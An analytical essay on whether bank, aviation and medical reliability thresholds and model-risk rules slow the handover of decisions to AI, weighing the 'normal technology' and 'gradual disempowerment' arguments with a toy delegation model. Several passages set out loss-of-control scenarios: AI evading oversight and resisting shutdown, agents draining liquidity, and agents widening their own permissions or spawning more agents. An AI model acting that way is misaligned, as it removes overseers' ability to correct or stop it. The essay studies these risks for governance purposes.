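# Do Sector Reliability Thresholds Slow the Handover of Consequential Decisions to AI?

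## What reliability thresholds are and what it means to hand a decision to AI

A reliability threshold is how dependable a system must be shown to be before an institution may use it in a given role. Banks, hospitals and airlines work under many of these thresholds. Regulators and professions set most of them with older technology in mind, to keep faulty credit models, unsafe treatments and failing aircraft parts from hurting people. The same thresholds now bear on how much these institutions let AI systems decide. Some researchers worry that people could lose control of AI by giving it too many decisions too quickly. If they are right, it matters whether thresholds slow the handover, and whether slowing it in a bank helps when a less regulated firm can go ahead.

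### One loan, five ways

Take an application for a $20,000 personal loan. Refusing it is a *consequential decision*, meaning one whose error seriously harms someone or is hard to reverse. Moving funds and choosing a medical treatment are others. A bank can bring AI into the loan decision to very different degrees, and Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a scale for them with five levels, T0 to T4. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and the draft comes from a working group at MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks. The group adapted the scale partly from the one engineers use for automated driving. Applied to the loan, it looks like this:

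| Level | What happens to the application | Who or what takes over when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The system reads the file and suggests an answer. A loan officer does the rest. | Nobody needs to: the officer is already doing the work. |
| T1 | The officer asks for single steps, such as a draft letter to the applicant, and checks each one. | The officer, at every step. |
| T2 | The system pulls the credit record, verifies income and fills in the form, but waits for the officer's approval before each entry into the bank's records. | The officer, continuously. |
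| T3 | The system handles the whole application and passes the file to the officer only when it meets uncertainty or a preset warning sign. | The officer, after a handoff. |
| T4 | The system grants or refuses the loan within preset limits and nobody approves the decision. Software blocks anything outside the limits. | The system, by going into a tested safe state. Staff find out afterwards. |

Only the T2 row uses Hsu and colleagues' own loan example. Their T3 example is a tool that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades, and their T4 example is the fraud models that accept or decline a card payment within milliseconds. Banks gave that narrow T4 decision to software well before people talked about AI agents.

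*Handover* is the transfer of a decision from a person to an AI system. It happens by degrees, from advice to unattended action, shown in the table from top to bottom. A system's *autonomy level* is how much it does without a person's approval, together with who or what takes over when it fails. Many of the systems at issue are *AI agents*, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text or estimates. Handover does not require an agent, however. For example, a bank that automatically refuses applicants based on an ordinary credit score has handed over the decision to refuse them.

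The level is assigned to each deployment, so the same product can be T0 in one bank and T4 in another. To determine it, Hsu and colleagues would check the approval logs for how long officers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, because a bank cannot establish its level just by writing "a human approves" into its policy. If officers approve by reflex, a nominal T2 system counts as T3.

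A higher level is also not always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues think a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system that relies on a person who has stopped paying attention. They grade the actions a system may take separately from its autonomy, in twelve classes that run roughly from reversible to irreversible. Reading records is at the bottom, and drafting a memo is a little higher. Moving funds is irreversible, and changing access permissions and creating further agents are near the top. On that grading alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads records is a smaller risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A description of how much a bank has handed over therefore needs to cover both how much human approval its systems require and what is at stake in their actions.

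### What counts as a threshold

Dependability requires more than a good average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide it into four parts, and a very capable system can do badly on all of them. For the loan system, consistency would roughly mean that the same file gets the same answer twice. Robustness would mean that a reworded letter or a reordered database column doesn't change the answer. Predictability would mean that when the system reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Safety would mean that when the system does go wrong, the damage stays within bounds.

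The simplest reliability threshold is a number, such as the maximum failure rate tolerated in aviation. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to makers of large aircraft, sets lower limits for more harmful failures. A failure that distresses passengers and adds significantly to the crew's workload may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which usually means losing the aircraft. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so manufacturers argue that they meet that limit by analyzing how failures can combine, rather than by demonstrating it in flight. The FAA treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment.

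Banks have numerical thresholds too. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses, but only while the model keeps passing a test that counts its misses. The committee's *Internal models approach* requires the model to estimate each day a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss counts as a miss, so a sound model should have two or three misses over 250 trading days. Up to four leave the bank in a green zone. Five to nine put it in an amber zone, where its capital requirement rises. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where the supervisor raises the requirement further or may forbid the model. These boundaries allow for chance. If misses are independent of one another, a sound model will still leave the green zone in about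 one year out of nine, but it will almost never reach ten misses.

If a single trading desk's model has more than 12 misses in a year, the desk must use a standard formula instead of the model to calculate capital, but it can keep trading. A threshold applies to a particular role, so a system that fails in one role may still be used in another.

A threshold can also be a procedure that a system must go through whatever its score. In finance this is usually *validation*, in which people independent of the developers check that a model is sound and works for its intended use. For trading models, the Basel Committee requires a risk control unit that is independent of the traders, reports directly to senior management and tests the models regularly. These checks are meant to limit *model risk*, the chance of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Independent checkers achieve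 little without expertise and authority, so bankers also ask for *effective challenge*, critical review by people with enough of both to change how the bank uses the model. How strict these procedures are depends on *materiality*, or how much the model matters to the institution or its customers, much as the rate the FAA tolerates depends on severity. Procedures also differ in how binding they are. A US bank, for example, faces no supervisory criticism for departing from the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

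Other thresholds are unwritten norms about what a profession, an insurer or a court will tolerate. A doctor who follows a bad AI recommendation may have to persuade a court that a competent colleague would have done the same. No statute attaches an error rate to that test, but a hospital's lawyers may still treat it as the strictest limit they face. Norms for AI agents are still forming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists the question of who pays for harm caused by agents among the open problems for policymakers, especially when several agents interact and it is hard to find out when and how something failed.

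### Losing control, suddenly or gradually

*Loss of control* means a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, or take decisions back from them. Usage varies a good deal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for an agreed definition and found none, so it sorts cases by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, on the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets around one guardrail qualifies. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

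In the more familiar, sudden form of loss of control, an AI system evades oversight and people find they cannot shut it down. A sudden loss can also happen without any system working against people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes a case in which many agents compete for resources so quickly that they drain financial liquidity before anyone can step in.

In the gradual form, institutions delegate one decision after another, because competitors do or because the system has earned their trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists this as one route to loss of control and refers to work on "gradual disempowerment", the slow growth of AI's economic, cultural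 and governmental influence at people's expense. The two forms can also combine. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes threats and vulnerabilities that accumulate until a trigger point, when control is lost.

The quality of the evidence depends on the route to loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade means that evidence exists but has serious gaps, and it is not an estimate of probability. They looked only at AI systems that actively resist control. They left out loss of control through delegation, the route most directly relevant to banks and hospitals, so their verdict is little evidence for or against that route.

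### Three questions

Whether thresholds make loss of control less likely depends on three things.

Thresholds may or may not delay handover. A bank might reach T3 or T4 on personal loans years later than it would have without them, or at the same time.

Reliability thresholds may not delay the decisions that matter for control, because those are not always the ones that hurt customers. Wrongly refusing a loan harms the applicant, but the bank can find the mistake and lend the money after all. An agent that widens access permissions or creates more agents may harm no customer that day, but it expands what AI systems in the bank can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of the setting that bear most on loss of control: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A threshold based on credit losses could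 therefore delay the handover of decisions to the loan agent but not to the agent that runs the servers.

*Displacement* is the movement of an activity or risk from actors bound by a rule to actors who are not. If the bank stays at T2 but borrowers switch to a lending app that runs a similar model at T4 outside bank supervision, the handover has still happened, with less oversight.

Thresholds reduce the danger only if the answers come out as yes, yes and mostly no.

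### The problem of the counterfactual

If a survey found that most banks keep their AI at T2 or below, effective thresholds would be only one possible explanation. The systems may be too weak. According to the International AI Safety Report, no technique yet gives AI the reliability that critical domains require, and when Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Even a firm with no regulator would hesitate to use such a system. The bank may also be cautious by choice, as in one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, where a bank's own governance process forbids a payments agent to move funds. Fear of lawsuits or the costs of connecting new software to old could also keep banks at T2 or below.

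The real question is what the same bank would have done without the rule. Some notation helps. Let *r* be the reliability that a system has demonstrated, *f* the bar the firm would set for itself, and *t* the bar that the rule sets. The rule delays handover only while

*f* ≤ *r* < *t*.

Even without the rule, the firm would not use the system below *f*, and the rule allows its use at *t* and above. So a rule that seems strict may cause no delay if the firm's own threshold, *f*, is at least as high as *t*.

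Demonstrating reliability takes time even when the system is good. Suppose a rule requires fewer than one wrongful refusal in 10,000 decisions. To show with 95% confidence that its system meets this threshold, the bank would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no wrongful refusals. It may have to repeat the process for a new version of the model. The sample assurance profiles that Hsu and colleagues drew up expire after a month or when the model changes materially, whichever comes first.

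However, the bars are not independent, since a bank's own caution may be a guess at what its examiner will say next year, in which case *f* partly reflects *t*. A threshold might also speed up handover. Hsu and colleagues argue that finance is adopting agents more slowly than the technology warrants, partly because there is no shared way to assess them. If so, a clear standard would let banks move sooner. Hsu and colleagues are promoting such a standard, so their claim calls for some care, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls agent safety and security a key bottleneck to adoption.

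Some kinds of evidence distinguish between these explanations better than others. Theoretical arguments can give the likely direction of an effect but seldom its size. The text of a rule shows whether it covers AI agents at all, and if it does not, something else must be the direct cause of low autonomy. Tests of agents give an estimate of *r*. If agents fail to meet requirements that any sensible firm would set, their weakness is enough to explain low autonomy.

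Surveys record the levels that firms use and the reasons their managers give. The reasons are less trustworthy than the levels, since a manager risks nothing by blaming the regulator, and a comparison of regulated and unregulated firms doing the same task would be better evidence than either. Experiments on human approval can check the reported levels. If loan officers approve whatever the system proposes, some of what the survey records as T2 is really T3, and there is less delay to explain. Case histories from medicine, roads and aviation show when a technology worked, when the regulator allowed it, and whether use followed.

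Studies of past rules come closest to an experiment, because a rule takes effect on a known date and binds some firms but not neighbouring ones, although most of those rules had nothing to do with AI. Recent incidents are the weakest evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because incident reports cover failures that nobody caught in time and leave out handovers that never took place.

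## Arguments that thresholds slow delegation, and arguments that competition defeats them

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will be slow to trust AI with consequential decisions and that people will keep control of it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in early 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that competition will push institutions to hand decisions over anyway, until people have little influence over the economy, culture or the state. Neither work is mainly about banks, and both rely much more on reasoning about incentives than on measurements.

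### Why institutions might hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to compare it to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They explained later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. Their case about delegation has three premises: safety already strongly limits how fast AI spreads in high-consequence work, badly controlled AI makes no business sense, and when companies race to cut corners, the race stays within one sector, whose own rules can end it.

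To argue that safety limits slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a list they had compiled of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime, or what will happen to them. Most of this software uses decades-old statistics, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex machine learning is rare, and they found none of the transformer models that underlie today's chatbots. They conclude that adoption in these fields runs decades behind invention, and they think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to foresee how a more complex model will fail. Regulators enforce many of the limits, for example when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Organizations add their own by trying a system on low-stakes work first, so a system with poor judgment should fail long before anyone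 lets it make a serious decision.

The list is better evidence of how sophisticated the software is than of how much it decides. It is also consistent with institutions having handed over many decisions long ago to programs as simple as a credit score. Nor does it show what causes the lag. Institutions may still use regression because it predicts nearly as well as anything else from a few variables, or because nobody wants to replace a system that works. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for more empirical work on how long the lag is and why it exists.

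A sympathetic reply in the British magazine Prospect offers a more recent case. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Heavy use of AI can therefore coexist with more jobs for specialists. However, the number of radiologists doesn't show how often they overrule the software, which would be a better measure of handover.

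The business premise is plausible, because errors cost money and a firm that cannot see what its software is doing will make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI do whole tasks, but they think the extra risk will naturally limit this. That will happen only if a firm finds out about the errors before it relies on the system and then has to pay for them, and neither is guaranteed. Hospitals adopted a widely sold tool for detecting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan may lose a little interest, while the applicant loses much more and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

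Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail in this way, and their account of races depends on it. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early airlines all competed by skimping on safety, because the harm fell on workers and customers. The races ended when regulators used inspections, liability or labeling to make the companies answer for that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same remedy should work for AI, one sector at a time. They give social media as a case where it has not worked. TikTok's success pushed its competitors towards algorithmic feeds, regulators were slow to act, and researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds do. It is much harder to trace a rise in teenage unhappiness to a feed than to trace a plane crash to an airline.

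Gradual loss of control would be more like the feed. If a thousand banks each hand over one more kind of decision, no single handover causes the outcome, and no court or regulator could make any one bank pay for its part. Sector rules could therefore end competition that harms customers without reducing the risk of gradual loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because much of it is classified and its dynamics are different. This is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it excludes a hard case for their third premise, since in an arms race the government that would have to write the rule is also a competitor. For civilian uses, they expect little pressure on countries to relax their rules, because a country that permits careless deployment mostly hurts itself. They compare this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons.

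Competition among AI developers also casts doubt on the idea that races stay within a sector. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes how companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to suggest that developers coordinate to slow AI progress. They would have little reason to do so if each could safely slow down alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they were writing about races to deploy AI, not to develop it. But banks, hospitals and airlines can all buy from the same developer. If that developer rushes, the flaws in its AI reach all of them, and a bank supervisor has no authority over the developer's pace.

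### Why competition might win

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens, and people lose influence even if nobody plans it and every AI system does what its owner asks.

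They expect AI to become better and faster than company managers at decisions such as those about investment and supply chains, so that a company that keeps strict human oversight loses to one that does not. They also expect AI to spread because a company can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. And they think the law favors AI, because employers of people have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI works in what they call a "regulatory vacuum".

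That last description is wrong about banks. International standards already govern when a bank may rely on its own trading model, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors have strict rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. The point about cost still holds, because a bank pays social security contributions for a loan officer but not for a program. The law therefore makes it more profitable to hand decisions to AI, even where it doesn't give the bank more freedom to do so.

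Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the other camp that requiring a person to approve every decision usually ends badly, because the person starts approving decisions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They would replace it with lighter controls, such as audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, narrow permissions and automatic stops. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can oversee AI work at all once there is enough of it and it moves fast enough. Which of them is right may depend on who does the overseeing. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. If it can, companies can save money by automating supervision too.

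Competitive pressure also depends on the type of decision. If a loan officer's review costs $20, that is 0.1% of a $20,000 loan, which a bank can afford. On a card payment that earns the bank a few cents, a human review would cost many times the revenue, which helps explain why banks automated those decisions so early. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for small, fast and frequent decisions and weaker for large, slow ones, unless customers come to expect instant answers there too.

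Kulveit and colleagues give no example of a firm that lost its market because it supervised its AI too closely. Narayanan and Kapoor have at least one example of the opposite, since the most cautious of the big self-driving car companies is also the leader. But a single industry, in which regulators punished a careless rival, can't settle whether competition defeats thresholds. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised.

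People who argue that competition defeats thresholds can best answer the claim that sector rules can end a race to automate by pointing out that companies influence the rules. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to shape policy and public opinion, and firms that profit from automation will have similar reasons to lobby. Regulators may then lower or remove a threshold after five years, even though no system has met it.

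Even if competition defeats the thresholds, delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment would require losing these too, and Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate argument for each stage. A bank that lets software grant loans keeps most of its control if it could go back to loan officers within a month.

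### A simple model of when a firm delegates

A small calculation, using only invented numbers, makes each side's assumptions easier to see.

Suppose a bank saves an amount *g* each time software makes a decision instead of an employee. The software is wrong with probability *p*, and each error does damage *L*, counting everyone it hurts. The bank bears a share *s* of that damage, and customers or others bear the rest. Assume for now that the employee never makes mistakes. Errors then cost the bank *psL* per decision on average, so it gains from delegating when *psL* < *g*, or

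*p* < *g* / (*sL*).

This cut-off is the bank's own threshold, expressed as an error rate. With *g* = $20 and *L* = $50,000, a bank that bears all the damage delegates once the software's error rate falls below 0.04%, or one in 2,500 decisions. If the bank bears only a fifth of the damage, it delegates once the rate falls below 0.2%, or one in 500. The error rate at which software becomes "too error prone to make business sense" therefore depends on how much of the damage the bank bears.

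If a regulator makes the bank bear the full loss, the software has to become five times as reliable before the bank will use it. This takes log₂(5) × 6, or about 14 months, if error rates halve every six months. The table shows the effects of this change and some others.

| Change | Error rate at which the bank delegates | Effect on the date of handover |
|---|---|---|
| The bank bears all the damage instead of a fifth | 0.2% → 0.04% | 14 months later |
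| The same, but errors halve only every two years | 0.2% → 0.04% | 56 months later |
| The same, but errors halve every month | 0.2% → 0.04% | 10 weeks later |
| A bank that bears all the damage also loses $60 of business per decision to faster rivals | 0.04% → 0.16% | 12 months sooner |
| Taxes on employment add $5 to the saving of a bank that bears all the damage | 0.04% → 0.05% | 2 months sooner |
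| A rule forbids delegation above one error in 10,000, for a bank that bears a fifth of the damage | 0.2% → 0.01% | 26 months later |

Full liability delays delegation by 14 months, but almost all of that delay disappears if competitors take $60 of business for every decision the bank leaves to humans. This illustrates the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. But the bank loses the $60 only if its competitors can delegate earlier. If the same liability binds them, they wait too, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the race disappears. So the disagreement depends largely on whether a rule covers everyone who competes for the same customers. A fixed limit also withstands competition better than liability does. Rivals can make waiting more expensive, but a bank that may not delegate while the error rate is above one in 10,000 has to wait however much it loses, unless it gives up the business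 or gets the limit changed.

The model's clearest result is that stricter thresholds add little delay. Each halving of the permitted error rate delays handover by six months, so making a threshold ten times stricter adds about 20 months, however strict it was to begin with. As long as error rates keep falling, a fixed threshold delays handover but does not limit how much is eventually handed over.

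The rate at which errors fall matters more than the threshold. The six-month halving time is an assumption, and Rabanser and colleagues' finding of only small recent gains in reliability suggests that errors may fall more slowly. They could also start to fall faster. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If errors then halved every month, the same liability rule would delay the handover by ten weeks.

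A threshold can act as a cap on delegation in two situations. The first is when the error rate stops falling before it reaches the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many tasks have an error rate that nobody can get below, because the world is partly random, and that people are often close to it already. The second is when checking takes too long. Showing that a model meets a limit of one error in 10,000 takes 30,000 checks, and reviewers who get through 100 decisions a day need 300 working days, well over a year, to do them. If the developer replaces the model every six months and the regulator wants fresh evidence each time, no version ever qualifies. This second kind of cap lasts until somebody finds a faster way to check, and firms would have a strong incentive to find one.

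The bank's calculation is also wrong for very large losses. A bank with $1 billion of capital cannot pay for $10 billion of damage, so it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, whatever its legal liability. Narayanan and Kapoor list a version of this problem among the reasons their optimism might be misplaced, noting that a company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation.

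### When a delay is worth having

If thresholds mostly delay delegation, their value depends on what institutions do with the extra time. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates governments that rely on very advanced AI. In the simulation, people's capacity to contest the AI's decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as formal ways to challenge a decision, extend this to 25 to 35 years but don't change the outcome. The figures come from equations about a future nobody has observed, so they are not a forecast, but they illustrate how a safeguard can work as designed and still only delay the loss of that capacity.

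Kapoor and Narayanan themselves argue that buying time is not enough. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal at all. He accepts their view of the labor market but thinks the dangers justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that keeping dangerous capabilities away from the public would gain a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They also concede that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. Thresholds in banks and hospitals have the same limit, because they slow only those who seek permission.

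A 14-month delay at a bank could be more useful than a delay of a few months in releasing a model, if the bank uses the time to learn. For example, loan officers could correct decisions that the software proposes, which would give the bank a record of the software's errors. The bank would not get this record if a threshold banned even supervised use, so the extra time could be wasted.

The bank can also use the time to improve oversight, for example by building monitoring tools or testing a way to switch back to human decisions. However, the system that passes is more capable than the one the bank would have used 14 months earlier. It makes a fifth as many errors, but it may also be harder to understand. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and add that there is no agreed measure of either. In their terms, the delay helps only if control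 improves faster than capability in the meantime.

Preserving human skills is the weakest reason to expect a benefit from delay. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it, so keeping human loan officers for longer may do little to preserve human judgment in lending. A bank that plans to automate lending in two years has little reason to train new officers today, and graduates have little reason to apply. By the time the software passes the threshold, the people who could have taken the decisions back may already have retired. A rule meant to preserve those skills has to require banks to keep teaching and using them.

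### When the software makes fewer mistakes than people

So far the employee in the model has been perfect. Real employees make mistakes, and the bank bears its share of the damage from those as well. If an employee errs with probability *h*, the bank gains from delegating when

*p* < *h* + *g* / (*sL*).

If the human error rate *h* is 1%, a bank that bears a fifth of the damage delegates once the AI's error rate falls to 1.2%, and one that bears all of it delegates at 1.04%. Full liability then delays handover by about five weeks instead of 14 months, because the delay shrinks as the human error rate rises.

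Once the software is better than the employee, liability speeds up handover. Say the software errs 0.5% of the time. Keeping the employee then costs a fully liable bank $270 per decision ($20 in wages and $250 in extra errors), while a bank that bears only a fifth of the damage loses $70. Full liability, which earlier made the bank cautious, now gives it almost four times as much financial incentive to delegate. Professional norms could change in the same way. Hospital lawyers who now warn doctors against following bad AI recommendations might one day warn them against ignoring good ones.

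Having a person check the software may not preserve the human role. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, accepts much of what they claim about slow institutions but argues that this slowness is evidence about the institutions, with little bearing on AI. It warns of what happened in chess, where former world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a program would beat the program alone, but from around 2013 the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because machines win there through speed, and most work doesn't depend on speed. The reply gives the counterexample of protein structures, where speed was not the obstacle. Human progress had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and an AI system reached about 90%. Loans may be more like elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can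 forecast much better than trained people already do.

Unlike liability, a fixed limit can keep the less reliable decision-maker in place. In the earlier example, the rule forbids delegation above one error in 10,000, and employees err once in 100. If the software's errors halve every six months, it takes about 40 months to get from the employees' error rate to the permitted one. Throughout that time, customers suffer more errors than they would if the bank delegated. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to delays of this kind. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

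That position is consistent with their earlier one, but it means that a reliability threshold helps people who worry about control only temporarily. The threshold is justified entirely by the harm that errors do to people, so when the software makes fewer errors, the same reasoning supports handover. Kulveit and colleagues' worry begins at that point, since they expect people to lose influence to systems that work well.

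Once AI is more reliable than people, anyone who still wants a person to decide needs another reason. Sahoo would reserve some high-impact government decisions for people even where AI chooses better, because people who stop deliberating lose the ability to do it. In the bank example, if the software improves to one error in 1,000 decisions while employees still make one in 100, keeping the employees costs $470 per decision in wages and avoidable damage. A regulator would struggle to defend that expense for ordinary loans, but could more easily defend it for a decision that comes up a few times a year, such as whether to widen an AI agent's own permissions.

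## What bank rules on model risk require, and where they stop

The last calculation used an invented limit of one error in 10,000. US bank regulators set no such limit for credit models. From 2011 until April 2026, they instead described a procedure in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. The procedure could delay or stop a model, but the bank chose how accurate the model had to be.

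### A credit model under the 2011 guidance

Suppose a bank's lending team builds a statistical model to estimate how likely an applicant for a $20,000 loan is to default. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, so the bank adds this one to an inventory of all its models. The entry covers the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, who is responsible for it and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. Completing the entry takes little time, but the requirement makes it harder for the team to start using the model unnoticed, because internal auditors should check that the inventory is complete.

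The bank then decides how material the model is. The Federal Reserve did not prescribe tiers, so banks drew up their own. A model that decides most of a large bank's consumer lending would get the fullest review, while a community bank with a few simple models could do much less. The developers also have to document the model well enough for an outsider to follow it, and test it on extreme inputs and under unusual market conditions. Validators can do little until they have the documentation and test results, so careless developers can delay their own model.

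Validation is the main hurdle. For the credit model, the validators would ask whether the variables make sense, whether a small change in income changes the estimate a lot, and how the estimates compare with a credit bureau's. They would also run the model on past loans from a period that the developers had not used. Suppose it predicts that 3% of 1,000 borrowers would default, but 6% did. Unless something like a recession hit all the borrowers at once, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the validators would have to look for a fault.

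If validators find serious deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight limits, until the developers fix them. If the developers can't, the bank should reject the model. Risk-control staff need the authority to restrict a model's use even if the lending team objects. They can grant temporary exceptions, with a deadline for finishing the validation. A bank that lacks the data for a full check may use the model with other safeguards.

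After approving a model, the bank should review it at least once a year and validate it again after any material change. It should also track how often loan officers override the model, because frequent overrides suggest that it needs rebuilding. The guidance does not treat a very low override rate as a warning sign, although it could mean that the officers have stopped checking the model's output.

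None of these steps sets an acceptable error rate. Each bank chooses its own bar, *f* in the earlier notation, through its accuracy targets and its tolerance for discrepancies. A model whose results consistently fall outside the tolerance needs adjusting or rebuilding. The procedure puts independent people in charge of enforcing the bar, which can matter a good deal because a lending team that earns more by making more loans is a poor judge of its own model. The procedure also takes time, and because the guidance contains no deadlines, the delay depends largely on how many validators a bank employs and how many other models are waiting.

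Under this procedure, validators will also tend to catch bad loans more reliably than wrongful refusals, because they compare the model's estimates with what borrowers later did, and a refused applicant has no loan from the bank to repay. The bank can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, for example by looking at their record with other lenders or by lending to a small random sample of people it would otherwise refuse, but the guidance does not specifically call for either.

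### The April 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation and effective challenge but is less demanding of banks and covers fewer systems.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only a complex one, which leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them |
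| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Use before validation is complete | Possible with other safeguards, for example when data are scarce | Possible with other safeguards, for example when the business need is urgent |
| Regular review | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use warrant |
| Harm that counts as model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
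| Generative AI and AI agents | No mention | Out of scope |

Little changes for the credit model at a large bank. At a bank with $20 billion in assets, the guidance usually no longer applies, and the model has to satisfy only the bank's internal rules. Software that refuses everyone with more than two missed payments now falls outside the guidance at a bank of any size, even if nobody reviews its refusals. The narrower definition of model risk also makes mistaken refusals less visible, since they lose the bank little money. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on how examiners should review credit-scoring models on the same day.

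The 2026 text promises banks no supervisory criticism for departing from it, but they already had much of this protection. The agencies adopted the principle as a regulation in 2021, and the federal regulation that CustomsMobile reprints forbids OCC examiners to criticize a bank for "non-compliance" with any supervisory guidance. So even the 2011 procedure worked mainly through the examiner's influence and the bank's wish to avoid trouble. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of safe conduct, but the 2026 text gives them much less to cite.

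Researchers could test whether the old procedure was holding back ordinary credit models by comparing banks just below the $30 billion line with banks just above it. If it was, the banks below the line should now adopt new models faster. Researchers could not learn anything about agents this way, because the guidance excludes agents for both groups.

### What still binds generative AI and agents

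The agencies say in a footnote that generative and agentic AI are too new and changing too fast for the guidance to cover. Agents never fit the 2011 definition of a model well, because it required a quantitative output, and an agent that writes to an applicant or enters a decision in the bank's records does not produce one. In 2011 the agencies still asked banks to apply a rigorous control process to such qualitative methods. The new footnote leaves each bank to determine the controls through its own risk management.

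The guidance can apply to only part of a single loan decision. If an agent uses the credit model to estimate the chance of default, the guidance covers the model but not the agent, which reads the payslips, decides whether to ask for more documents and acts on the estimate. A bank could therefore validate the estimate carefully and still have no regulator's standard for the agent.

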